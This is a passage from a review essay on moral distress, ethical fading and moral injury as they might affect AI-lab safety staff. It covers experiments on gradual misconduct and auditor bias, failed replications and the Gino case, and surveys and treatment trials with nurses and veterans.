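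Transgression fits less well because the feared catastrophe is still hypothetical, so most safety staff have no single harmful act to remember. Their compromises also tend to be gradual, while the chain leading to moral injury starts with an abrupt event. One could reply that exposing people to a serious risk without their consent is already wrong, even if the risk never materializes, and that misleading readers of a safety report is wrong on the day of publication. The 2009 definition does include subtle acts that violate a moral code only "upon reflection." Still, in later work on US veterans, Litz and colleagues place lesser moral stressors, which can lead to distress, lower on a continuum that ends in injury. On that view, an overruled objection would normally cause distress, and injury would be more likely after a grave betrayal or an actual disaster.

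The nearest discussion in the AI literature is about people who use AI systems. Kate Devitt argues that soldiers who work with AI targeting systems may suffer moral injury, or detach themselves, when an attack harms civilians and they take the blame for decisions they barely controlled. In Devitt's account, the people who create and maintain such systems face little accountability. Safety staff at a lab are closer to this group than to the soldiers, and may blame themselves for harms that nobody else traces to them.

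### Post-traumatic stress, burnout and a stretched term

Litz and Kerig complain that acceptance of moral injury has outpaced scientific knowledge and that researchers use the term in widely varying ways. They leave open whether moral injury is distinct from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose official symptoms now include negative beliefs about oneself and some moral emotions. Six years later, Litz (2025) still calls the state of the science "immature," with poor measurement and no agreed theory.

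There are some grounds for distinguishing moral injury from PTSD. Theories of PTSD start mostly from fear, whereas theories of moral injury start from guilt, shame or betrayal. In one study that Litz and colleagues (2009) cite, Vietnam veterans who had killed in light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat but had not killed. Danger alone would not explain that result. But the researchers measured PTSD symptoms, so the result also shows how much the two conditions overlap.

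Burnout is a response to chronic stress at work. *We are still in it*, which models burnout and moral injury in crisis response programs, defines burnout by exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of effectiveness. A safety researcher who works every weekend before a launch could burn out while agreeing with every decision. A lighter workload should help her, but it would do less for a colleague who thinks the launch is wrong. Outsiders who read in a resignation letter that someone was exhausted cannot tell whether the cause was overwork or moral disagreement.

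Some of the experts interviewed for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* value the term "moral injury" because it helps people describe experiences that are hard to express, while others warn that broad use will dilute it. Litz and Kerig report a concern that normal responses to moral conflict will be treated as an illness. At a lab, for example, a manager who hears that a critic is "injured" may offer counseling instead of answering the criticism.

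### Voice, exit and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when an organization declines. They can leave (exit) or object and try to change things (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their objections more time to work. A credible threat to leave can strengthen an objection. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organization then loses its best critics.

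Hirschman also noticed that some organizations affect people even after they leave. A researcher who resigns because she fears a catastrophe is still just as exposed to it. Hirschman thought that members who cannot escape the harm by leaving may stay to prevent the worst, and that the worse things get, the more convinced they may become that they must stay. This loyalty can keep a valuable critic at the organization, but it can also keep her there long after anyone has stopped listening to her.

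The theories imply different patterns of judgment, voice and exit. Nobody has tested the predictions in this table on lab safety staff.

| | Judgment | Dissent | Attrition | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical fading | Moves toward the employer's interest, unnoticed | Little, since nothing seems wrong | Low; people stay and are calm | With distress, on both dissent and attrition |
| Moral distress | Own view of what is right holds at first; may go numb later | Objection, then silence if nothing changes | Rises with repeated episodes | With fading, most clearly in the early stage |
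| Moral injury from betrayal | Distrust of leaders, even when they are right | Angry, perhaps public | High | With injury from one's own acts, on dissent |
| Moral injury from one's own acts | Harsh toward oneself; avoids the subject | Little, since shame leads to hiding | Quiet withdrawal or departure | With fading, on calm and attrition |
| Reasoned disagreement | Follows the evidence in either direction | Specific; stops when someone answers it well | Depends on how serious the disagreement is | With fading and betrayal, on response to evidence |

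A team that raises no objections is the hardest case to interpret. Its members may have stopped seeing the ethical problem, objected for two years and given up, or examined the release and approved of it for good reasons. It would be hard to tell these cases apart with a survey taken on one day.

Distress and reasoned disagreement can also occur together, because a person with an excellent argument may suffer when her manager ignores it. Epstein and Hamric's model makes one distinctive prediction, that she will react more strongly to the fifth rushed test than to an identical first one. But her stronger reaction might be reasonable if she learned from the first four that a polite memo does not work.

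Nikolic (2026) asks how such departures affect the people who remain. *Adverse Moral Selection* argues that moral residue falls on whoever feels answerable for an outcome, who often did not cause it. After a failed resuscitation, the doctor in charge may be troubled by the death for days, while a colleague who forgot to order a vital supply feels nothing. If those who feel answerable tend to leave or go numb, hospitals will over time retain the staff who are least troubled, who will then rise to senior positions and set the standards. Nikolic offers this effect as a hypothesis and says that recruitment, mentoring and good leadership can counteract it.

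At a lab, the researcher who signed the report might likewise suffer more than the one who skipped a test. But Samuel Marks at Anthropic has the impression that more senior employees are more concerned, which does not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. This is one person's impression, and employees can be concerned about AI in general while no longer objecting to particular decisions.

### Does fading protect against injury?

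Ethical fading should protect people from moral injury in the short run. In Litz and colleagues' account, people suffer only once they notice that they have violated their own standards, and someone whose ethical concerns have faded does not notice. Numbness may even be a defense. *From moral distress to resilient ethical climate among general practitioners* uses the phrase "ethical stillness" for an insensitivity that protects health workers after repeated distress. This insensitivity harms anyone who relies on those workers to raise the alarm.

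The protection may not last. Soldiers can often absorb what they do while they live among comrades who share the same code, but some have difficulty once they return to their families. The moral conflict often surfaces when they leave the military, according to *The Psychiatric Ramifications of Moral Injury Among Veterans*. A safety researcher who leaves a lab also loses the colleagues who made its decisions seem normal. If she then sees that the limit she once defended at 20% had reached 35% with her approval, in steps of three points, she confronts the whole change at once. Fading could thus make the realization abrupt even though each compromise was small. Confidentiality might make this worse by preventing her from describing the decisions in detail to the people best placed to help her.

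Even then, moral injury may not follow. In *Caught between is and ought*, Te Brake and Nauta (2022) hold that unresolved dissonance can lead to moral injury, "but not as a matter of course." She may make amends, or find an honest explanation of her conduct that she can bear. She may also never notice the discrepancy, since people tend to remember their conduct as better than it was.

A researcher's later anguish would not prove that her ethical concerns had faded when she made a decision. Brown and Solbakk discuss a psychiatrist who persuades a reluctant patient to take a drug for depression. Two weeks later, the patient kills herself with an overdose of it. The psychiatrist reviews the case and still believes his decision was right given what he knew, but he feels terrible. A researcher who approved a model after careful thought could feel the same way if someone later used it to kill.

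## Experiments on gradual drift, framing and conflicts of interest

An outsider watching a developer release a model cannot tell whether a deadline or a stock grant changed anyone's judgment, because nobody sees what the same staff would have decided without it. Experimenters can get around this problem by giving two groups the same decision, changing one feature of the situation for one group, and comparing the results. But most participants are students playing for small sums, and several of the best-known findings, including the most direct test of gradual drift, have not held up.

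### When a fine turns ethics into arithmetic

The theory of ethical fading grew partly out of an experiment on penalties. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) had participants play managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution. Managers who faced a small fine and a low chance of inspection cooperated less than those who faced no sanction. A second study suggested that this was because the sanction changed how participants saw the choice. They tended to see it as an ethical decision when there was no sanction and as a business decision when there was one. As a business decision, polluting was still profitable because the sanction was weak.

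Moore and Loewenstein cite a similar result from outside the laboratory. When day care centers began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. But parents could infer from a small fine that lateness is not very serious, without any self-deception. Research on environmental rules also found that people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate when a formal sanction existed. Moore and Loewenstein suggest that penalties work best when they are severe and carry a moral judgment. A developer that docked a team's bonus by $500 for skipping a safety test would run the risk that Tenbrunsel and Messick describe.

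Labels can also affect behavior. Rees and colleagues review experiments in which people were less generous in a game when it was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "community," although the payoffs were the same. They take this as support for ethical fading, but players might also keep more money because the name "Wall Street" leads them to expect the other player to be selfish.

A framing experiment by Kern and Chugh, which Rees and colleagues also describe, most closely resembles a launch week. Under time pressure, negotiators who faced a loss were more likely to lie and to seek inside information than those who faced a gain. With more time, the difference disappeared. A safety team that sees a postponed launch as a loss might be in a similar position, and extra days would be a simple remedy, but one experiment with negotiators is limited evidence for this.

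### Does misconduct grow in small steps?

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) is the most direct test of gradual drift. One of its two authors no longer stands by it, but its design is still worth describing because the participants had a job much like a safety reviewer's. The 76 participants, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so they made more money by approving inflated ones. One time in ten, a computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if they had approved one that was too far off.

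The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw estimates that stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round, passed the 10% limit in the fourth round and reached $14 in the eleventh. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates. According to the published results, participants approved 52% of these estimates after the gradual rise and 24% after the sudden jump.

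In a second study, 74 people first went through the same process, then estimated the money themselves and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others. If these numbers were sound, small steps would have changed what people believed as well as what they were willing to sign. Even then, the experiment would be weak evidence that ethical concerns had faded, because people who had looked at a dozen rising estimates may have lost their sense of what $10 in pennies looks like.

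The paper's results may not be reliable. Many Co-Authors is a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record who collected and held the data for their joint papers. Bazerman reports there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in this paper and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims."

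David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues tested gradual misconduct with different tasks in four experiments for *The Slippery Slope* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, they found that people who got away with minor infractions could more easily justify serious ones. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, so their results do not show that anyone stopped noticing the ethical question. A review of earlier work in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) suggests that people disengage less when the consequences of a selfish act are more obvious to them, or when they concentrate on preventing bad outcomes. Safety staff may therefore disengage less, since prevention is their job.

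Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in the four studies of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). In one of them, as described in Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, 86 students played the chief executive of a construction company bidding for a project. Some could first invite a public official to a banquet and only later offer him a private vacation, while others could offer the vacation immediately. The odds of offering the vacation were 4.82 times as high in the second group. If 20% of the first group had offered it, for example, about 55% of the second would have. The payoffs were the same in both groups, and participants' moral evaluations of the acts did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that people who become corrupt gradually have to justify their behavior twice rather than once.

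A 2016 brain-imaging study by Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues gives limited support to the gradual account. In the study, 80 people advised a partner on the amount of money in a jar. When participants could gain by misleading the partner, they exaggerated more as the experiment went on. In the 25 participants who were scanned, the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, weakened as the lies continued. A larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next occasion. This looks like the numbing that Tenbrunsel and Messick described, but the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, and 25 people is a small sample. Dishonesty also did not escalate when only the partner benefited, so the pattern may not hold for a safety researcher who shades a result because she thinks her employer's lead is good for the world, rather than for her shares.

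The evidence on small steps is therefore mixed, and the type of task probably matters. Participants in the bribery game knowingly committed misconduct themselves, whereas reviewers at a developer mostly approve other people's work. The only study described here that put participants in a reviewer's role is the 2009 paper, which Bazerman has disowned. The earlier example, in which a release limit of 20% became 35%, does not depend on that paper, because the standard will move if reviewers compare each model only with the last one, whatever they notice or feel. Without the paper, though, there is much less reason to think reviewers would miss the change.

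### Paid to be accurate, and still leaning

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes the best laboratory comparison for an employee who grades the employer's model. Participants read the same information about a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor for one side. The auditors then privately estimated the company's true value, and they earned more the closer they came to the estimate of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that were 30% higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors.

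If the auditors had only been trying to please their clients, payment for accuracy should have brought their private estimates together. In further experiments of this kind, reported in 2010, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman found that people's private judgments were consistent with their public ones, and concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. This is closer to motivated reasoning than to ethical fading, because an auditor can be fully aware that honesty is at stake and still read ambiguous evidence in her client's favor. Moore and Loewenstein borrow a description of this process in which people ask "Can I believe it?" about conclusions they like and "Must I believe it?" about those they don't.

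Students and professionals both show the bias. Bazerman and his co-authors also describe a study in which 139 professional auditors judged whether the accounting in several ambiguous cases complied with the rules. The auditors were about 30% more likely to approve the accounting if they imagined that the company had hired them. The cases were hypothetical, so the auditors did not risk losing a client or being sued.

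Related experiments on bargaining suggest that the bias sets in as people read the evidence, if they already have a side. Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of participants to settle a lawsuit over a traffic accident. When participants knew which side they represented before they read the case file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their side afterwards. Telling people to be objective after they have read the evidence may therefore come too late. Safety staff always know whose model they are testing, so to use this finding, a developer would have to hide that from some reviewers until they had read the results and written down a judgment.

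The 30% figure does not apply directly to safety reports, because it measures the gap between two groups with opposite interests, not how far either group was from the truth. The gap would presumably shrink if the evidence were clearer, but safety evidence is often unclear, as when Anthropic's chemistry experts disagreed about how much one model had helped them. Safety staff also have differing interests. A researcher who has built her career on warning about deceptive models might read an ambiguous transcript as deception, for much the same reason that a colleague with valuable shares might read it as a harmless error. These experiments give no reason to expect only mistakes that make a model look safer.

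### The bankers who thought about their jobs

Professional identity might also influence honesty. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal published an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. Half answered questions about their jobs, and half about everyday matters such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing in advance which outcomes could earn them about $20 per toss. Honest reports should average about 50% winning tosses. The employees who had answered everyday questions reported 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2%, a difference of about two-thirds of a toss per person. Because the tosses were private, the researchers could detect cheating in the group but not tell who had cheated.

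People in other industries did not cheat more after thinking about their jobs, so Cohn and his co-authors blamed the business culture of banking. In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported that reminding bankers elsewhere of their jobs, including in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, had no significant effect on them. Cohn and his co-authors replied that banks willing to admit researchers may differ from banks that refuse. This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the bank in the original study, which had admitted researchers too.

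The safest conclusion is that one bank's employees behaved this way and that bankers in general may not. Many safety staff see themselves professionally as people who look for danger, so reminding them of their profession might just as well make them stricter. It would be a mistake to infer from this result that such a reminder makes them less honest.

### Failed replications and retractions

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task than students who had recalled ten books from high school. The finding became very popular, partly because people saw in it an easy remedy for cheating. In 2018 Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues published *Registered Replication Report*, which covered 25 replications with 5,786 participants, all following a protocol registered in advance. In the main analysis, participants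 who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the commandments than after recalling books. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it was in the opposite direction from the original finding. The result matters here because a moral reminder is the obvious remedy for ethical fading. A more specific reminder, such as a description of the people a model could harm, might still work.

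A second simple remedy fared even worse. In 2012 Mazar, Ariely, Gino, Bazerman and Lisa Shu reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of at the bottom. In 2020 the same five researchers and two new colleagues published six further studies that found no such effect, including a direct replication with 1,235 people. The following year, outside researchers showed that someone had fabricated the car-insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted the paper.

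Gino's work is also the subject of a separate dispute with Harvard. In 2021 the researchers behind Data Colada, a blog that examines published data, gave Harvard Business School a report on four studies co-written by Gino for which they had the strongest evidence of fraud. They said they believed many more of Gino's papers contained fake data. One of the four was a 2020 study in which 599 people wrote about their aspirations, their duties or a neutral subject. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024), written by one of the bloggers, compares the posted data with the original file that Harvard's investigators had identified and describes how the changes produced the published result. Gino was suing the bloggers for defamation at the time, but a court later dismissed those claims.

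Harvard's investigators found that Gino had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies the allegations. Her lawyers argued in court filings that Harvard had broken its own rules and had never proved grave misconduct (Ethier, 2026, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*). In *Out of Scope*, on her website, Gino argues that most of the studies are old, which makes misconduct harder both to prove and to disprove. Three of the four papers date from 2012, 2014 and 2015. She has also said that forensic experts on both sides disagreed with the timeline of computer files that Harvard relied on for the 2020 study (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

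In early November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims. The judge wrote that Harvard's decision to sanction her had a substantial basis in evidence but stressed that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026). Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider her breach of contract claim. The court has not entered a final judgment or decided Harvard's counterclaim, which concerns a data file that Gino presented in 2023 as the correct version. Harvard alleges that she fabricated the file and put it on her own laptop, as *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) explains. Gino denies this. Harvard has also asked for sanctions over evidence that it says she destroyed.

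The 2009 paper on gradual drift was not among the four papers that Data Colada reported to Harvard. A failed replication is not evidence of misconduct, since honest researchers often publish results that turn out to be wrong. Another team's preregistered *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* also failed to confirm the original study of how outcomes affect people's ethical judgments.

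The problem extends beyond a few authors. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) analyzed 286 statistical tests from 99 articles and estimated that about 38% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact replication, with a plausible range of 26% to 49%. Of all the tests, 69% were significant, but Bartoš estimated that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published every test they ran. This suggests that many nonsignificant results went unpublished. Bartoš did all the coding alone, and the articles appeared before 2019, so newer work may be better. The estimate applies to the literature as a whole and cannot show whether any particular experiment is wrong.

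### What is left

The table leaves out the retracted and disowned papers and asks what still supports each claim.

| Claim | Remaining evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a side biases judgment, even with pay for accuracy | Auditor role-play, professional auditors' judgments of cases, bargaining experiments | Strongest of the six; size at a developer unknown |
| A weak penalty can make people less cooperative | Tenbrunsel and Messick; day care fines | Plausible, but some sanctions have the opposite effect |
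| Small misdeeds lead to larger ones | *The Slippery Slope*; the 2016 brain-imaging study | Disputed; *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* points the other way |
| Reviewers overlook misconduct that grows slowly | None of the experiments above | Unsupported for now |
| Thinking about their profession makes bankers cheat | The 2014 study at one bank | Not found in other banking populations |
| A moral reminder or an early signature reduces cheating | None of the experiments above | Failed in large replications |

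The auditor experiments do not rely on Gino's data, and they found effects in the same direction across several kinds of task. They also differ from the cheating games that make up most of Bartoš's sample, so the 38% estimate does not apply to them directly. But most were run before the reforms that made researchers register their predictions, and nobody has repeated them on the scale of the Ten Commandments project. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore also worked together on many of them, so the agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had no ties to each other.

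The surviving evidence on drift gives fairly good reason to worry that safety staff will interpret unclear results in their employer's favor and sincerely believe the interpretation, but much less reason to think that they stop thinking about the ethical question. A developer that accepted this would put less effort into reminding staff of their values and more into deciding who interprets results and what those people know at the time.

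### From students to safety staff

A student who spends an hour valuing an imaginary company has almost no stake in it. If a randomly assigned role still changes her estimate, the bias does not require greed, years of loyalty or a large sum of money. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that optimistic people choose to work for sellers. Nobody can rule that out at an AI developer, where employees and the company chose each other.

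The effect could be larger or smaller among safety researchers than in the laboratory. A student who overvalues the company harms no one, but a safety researcher may believe that her mistake could help someone kill thousands of people, which gives her a strong reason to check her work carefully. She may also own shares worth more than everything else she has, which gives her a stronger motive for bias. An experiment with a $25 prize cannot show which of these differences matters more.

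Expertise could also reduce the bias or make it worse. An experienced evaluator knows which tests tend to mislead and is harder to fool with a single good score, but she also knows more legitimate reasons to discount a bad one. The professional auditors' judgments suggest that training does not remove the bias, but those auditors worked alone on short written cases, whereas safety staff have colleagues who criticize their drafts. Those colleagues might catch a biased reading if their interests differ, but they might miss it if they all hold shares in the same company.

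The long timescale is the hardest feature to reproduce in an experiment. In the penny experiment, the gradual change was over by the eleventh round of a single session, and the true value of the jar stayed at about $10. A safety researcher may watch a standard change over five years, during which the models, the safeguards and the evidence about misuse also change, so her judgment should change somewhat as well. Experimenters can treat any change in participants' answers as bias because they keep participants from learning anything that would justify a new answer, but they cannot control what a researcher learns over a career.

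## Surveys and clinical studies of nurses and soldiers

Nurses and soldiers can spend years in jobs that require them to do things they believe are wrong, which an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot reproduce. Researchers who survey them can learn how often this happens, how much it distresses them and who wants to leave afterwards. But they cannot randomly assign people to a badly run ward or a brutal deployment, so they can show correlations more easily than causes.

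### Scoring moral distress

Many studies of health workers use the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, a questionnaire with 27 items. Each item describes a situation, such as having to care for more patients than is safe. Respondents rate how often they face it and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4, and researchers multiply the two ratings. A nurse who faces the situation fairly often (3) and finds it extremely distressing (4) scores 12 out of 16 on that item. The scores for all 27 items add up to a total between 0 and 432 (*Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*).

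The scale multiplies how often an event happens by how much it distresses the nurse, so a rare but terrible event (1 × 4) counts the same as a constant irritation (4 × 1). A nurse who sees unsafe care every day and no longer minds it scores zero (4 × 0), the same as a nurse who never sees it. A low total can therefore mean either that care is good or that bad care no longer distresses the staff. Anyone who adapted the scale to look for ethical fading in a safety team would have to examine the two ratings separately. Even then, a researcher who reported frequent cuts to testing but no distress could have stopped seeing the ethical issue, or could have considered the cuts and approved of them. A researcher whose ethical concerns had faded completely might not report the cuts at all.

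The scale is based on a 32-item questionnaire that Corley and colleagues wrote for intensive care nurses in 2001. A shorter revision covered only clinical causes of distress, according to *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version*, so Epstein and colleagues added eleven items about teams and institutions. Researchers can now ask whether distress comes from patient care, the team, or the system, including staffing and hospital policy.

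### Wanting to leave and leaving

Health workers who want to leave their jobs usually report more moral distress than those who don't. *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* asked Japanese health professionals about leaving a clinical role because of moral distress, and the table gives their average total moral distress scores.

| Intention to leave | Score of those who had it | Score of the others |
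|---|---|---|
| In the past | 120 | 84 |
| Past or current | 114 | 86 |
| Current | 113 | 96 |

A total of 120 averages about 4.4 points per item, and 84 averages about 3.1. The last difference in the table could be due to chance.

Problems in the institution seem to matter more to nurses' intention to leave than problems with particular patients. In a survey of 79 intensive care nurses in Romania during the COVID-19 pandemic, only system-level causes of distress distinguished nurses who intended to leave from those who did not. The review *Correlates of turnover intention among nursing staff in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes this survey and another of 129 nurses at a hospital in Virginia, where nurses who intended to leave were more distressed. In the final statistical model, the Virginia nurses who saw problems in their work environment had about nine times the odds of intending to leave,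 but because the sample was small, the plausible range is 3 to 26 times.

*Linking Work Environment to Turnover Intention*, a study of emergency nurses in the Saudi city of Hail, proposes that a bad workplace causes moral distress, which makes nurses want to leave. That is plausible, but understaffing could also exhaust nurses and make them want to leave whatever they think about the ethics of their work. A nurse who has already decided to quit may also judge her ward more harshly. These surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether the harsh judgment or the wish to leave came first, and they do not separate the effect of staffing from that of a hospital's ethical climate.

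Some of the apparent effect of moral suffering on leaving a job may be an effect of burnout, because measures of the two overlap. *The psychometric properties of the Persian version* reports that scores on a moral injury questionnaire for health workers had a correlation of 0.57 with burnout. Squaring that figure shows that the two measures share about a third of their variation.

Many of these studies measure the intention to leave, which is much easier to track than departure. Some figures combine the two. *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia* cites a meta-analysis in which 27.7% of intensive care nurses intended to leave, for any reason. It also cites research in which up to 51% of emergency nurses named moral distress as a reason they had left a position or were thinking of leaving, but this figure doesn't show how many had left.

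*Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* reports intention to leave and actual departure separately for 45 cancer surgeons. Eight had considered leaving an earlier post because of moral distress, and three had left one for that reason. These numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers who count intention to leave as departure will overestimate attrition.

In *Moral distress thermometer*, a Swedish survey, about 80 health professionals rated their distress from 0 to 10. Those who had never considered leaving a position averaged 1.64, those who had left one averaged 1.92, and those who had considered leaving but stayed averaged 3.73. The people who left may have felt better because they left, or they may have been less distressed all along. If a similar pattern held at an AI developer, the most distressed safety staff would still work there, and an outsider who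 counted resignations would miss them.

### Counting events and measuring harm

Research on soldiers long relied on the Moral Injury Events Scale, in which respondents rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 6. Four statements are about the respondent's own conduct, such as "I acted in ways that violated my own moral code or values." Two are about other people's acts, and three are about betrayal, including "I feel betrayed by leaders who I once trusted." *Negative Posttrauma Cognitions Mediate the Association Between Morally Injurious Events* describes all three groups.

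Despite its name, the scale measures distress as well as events. One item reads "I am troubled by having witnessed others' immoral acts." A soldier who saw prisoners beaten and was not troubled could honestly disagree with it, and would look as if he had seen nothing. Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg (2018), in *Occupational moral injury and mental health*, point out that such items confuse exposure with its effects. Researchers who compare the scores with depression are partly comparing one kind of distress with another, which could make the events look more harmful than they are.

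*Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (Litz, Plouffe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which asks about troubling events and their effects separately. Respondents first choose the kind of experience that has troubled them in the past month: something they did or failed to do, something they saw others do, or something another person did or failed to do that directly affected them. They then rate 14 statements about its effects, such as "I blame myself" and "I lost trust in others." *Association of potentially morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms* gives a score range of 0 to 56. Half of the statements are about shame and half about broken trust, so the scale can distinguish people who condemn themselves from those who have lost faith in their leaders.

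A third questionnaire, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, also has questions about events followed by questions about symptoms. Its 18 symptom items give a score of up to 72, and researchers treat 27 or more as injury that interferes with daily life. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* (Griffin, Maguen and colleagues, 2025) used the scale to survey 1,232 US combat veterans, health workers and first responders. It also cites the figures in the table, which come from earlier work with the scale.

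| Group | Reported a morally troubling event | Scored above the cutoff for injury |
|---|---|---|
| US health workers | 50.8% | 7.3% |
| US combat veterans | 49.3% | 6.5% |
| US first responders | 41.6% | 4.1% |

In every group, far more people reported a potentially morally injurious event than scored above the cutoff for moral injury. Among those exposed to such an event, about one in seven health workers and one in ten first responders scored above the cutoff. A survey that counted only events would make moral injury look many times more common than it is.

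The percentages also depend on the criteria researchers use. Griffin and colleagues counted an event if a respondent agreed even "a little bit" that it had happened. By that rule alone, 924 of the 1,232 respondents qualified, or 75%. Two of the researchers then read respondents' descriptions of their worst event and excluded those too vague to classify, such as a wish to have known earlier what one knows now. The cutoff for injury is uncertain too. On the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, scores of 37 or more were associated with impaired functioning in an Australian sample, but *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, cautions that this threshold may not suit other populations.

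Griffin's sample is one of the better ones in this field. The respondents belonged to a standing survey panel that recruits households at random, so they had not joined out of an interest in moral injury. About two-thirds of those invited completed the survey. By contrast, people who answer an open invitation to discuss moral injury at work may well do so because they have suffered from it.

### Own acts, other people's acts and betrayal

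In a 2013 survey of US veterans, 25.5% of the 564 who had seen combat reported that other people's acts had violated their morals, 25.5% reported betrayal, and 10.8% reported that their own acts had violated their morals. *Moral Injury and COVID‐Related Stress Among Post‐9/11 Veterans* quotes these figures, which count only people who agreed moderately or strongly with an item on the Moral Injury Events Scale. Veterans may find it easier to report others' wrongdoing than their own, which may explain part of the gap.

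The types of event were also associated with different health outcomes. Veterans who reported violating their own values were more likely to have a current mental disorder and to think about suicide. Those who reported betrayal were more likely to have attempted suicide after deployment. *The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study* found that these associations remained after adjustment for the severity of combat, so combat severity does not fully explain them. Betrayal thus seems to be linked to harm that a person's own acts do not explain, as Jonathan Shay's original theory would predict. Among veterans who reported betrayal or wrongdoing by others, those with a stronger sense of purpose were less likely to think about suicide.

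Griffin and colleagues found a strong association between moral injury and suicidal thoughts across all three occupations. Of the people who screened positive for moral injury, 65.8% had thought about suicide in the previous two weeks, compared with 8.8% of everyone else. People with depression or PTSD are also more likely to think about suicide, so the researchers adjusted for both, as well as for age, sex, race and occupation. After these adjustments, people who screened positive for moral injury still had about 3.4 times the odds of suicidal thoughts and 6.2 times the odds of having ever attempted suicide.

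However, only about 74 people screened positive, and the survey covered lifetime suicide attempts, so some attempts could have come years before the event that caused the injury. People in despair may also judge their past conduct more harshly. The survey covered people's own acts and omissions and things they had seen, but not betrayal, so it may have missed people whose main grievance was against their leaders.

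The average associations across occupations are more modest. Williamson and colleagues combined 13 studies with 6,373 participants and found that exposure to morally troubling events accounted for 9.4% of the variation in PTSD symptoms, 5.2% in depression and 2.0% in suicidality. The PTSD figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which psychologists usually call moderate. More than 90% of the variation in PTSD symptoms must have other sources, including measurement error. Correlations for PTSD also varied widely between studies, from 0.02 to 0.65.

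The association with PTSD was about the same in military and civilian samples, which is some evidence that it is not specific to war. But with only a dozen studies, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. The pooled figures also provide little information about betrayal, because Williamson and colleagues averaged the results when a study reported several types of event. Twelve of the 13 studies questioned people only once.

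### Trials of treatment

Brett Litz, whose 2009 account of moral injury reshaped the field, has also developed a therapy called adaptive disclosure with his colleagues. In a standard cognitive therapy for PTSD, therapists often encourage patients to question their guilt, assuming that patients blame themselves too much. In adaptive disclosure, therapists accept that the blame may be deserved. The patient imagines confessing to a compassionate moral authority, such as a trusted relative, and then speaks in that person's voice. Typically this figure is dismayed by what happened, but tells the patient that he should make amends and can still do good. Between sessions, the patient begins to repair what he can, for example by volunteering.

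Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy*, randomly assigned 122 US marines and sailors with PTSD to one of the two therapies. They set out to show that adaptive disclosure was no worse, and found that average improvement in symptoms was almost identical. Adaptive disclosure took eight weekly sessions instead of twelve, although the sessions were longer. But only about a quarter of each group improved or recovered, if everyone with a missing final assessment is counted as unchanged. More than a third dropped out, and five patients in adaptive disclosure got worse in ways that appeared related to the study, compared with one in the other group.

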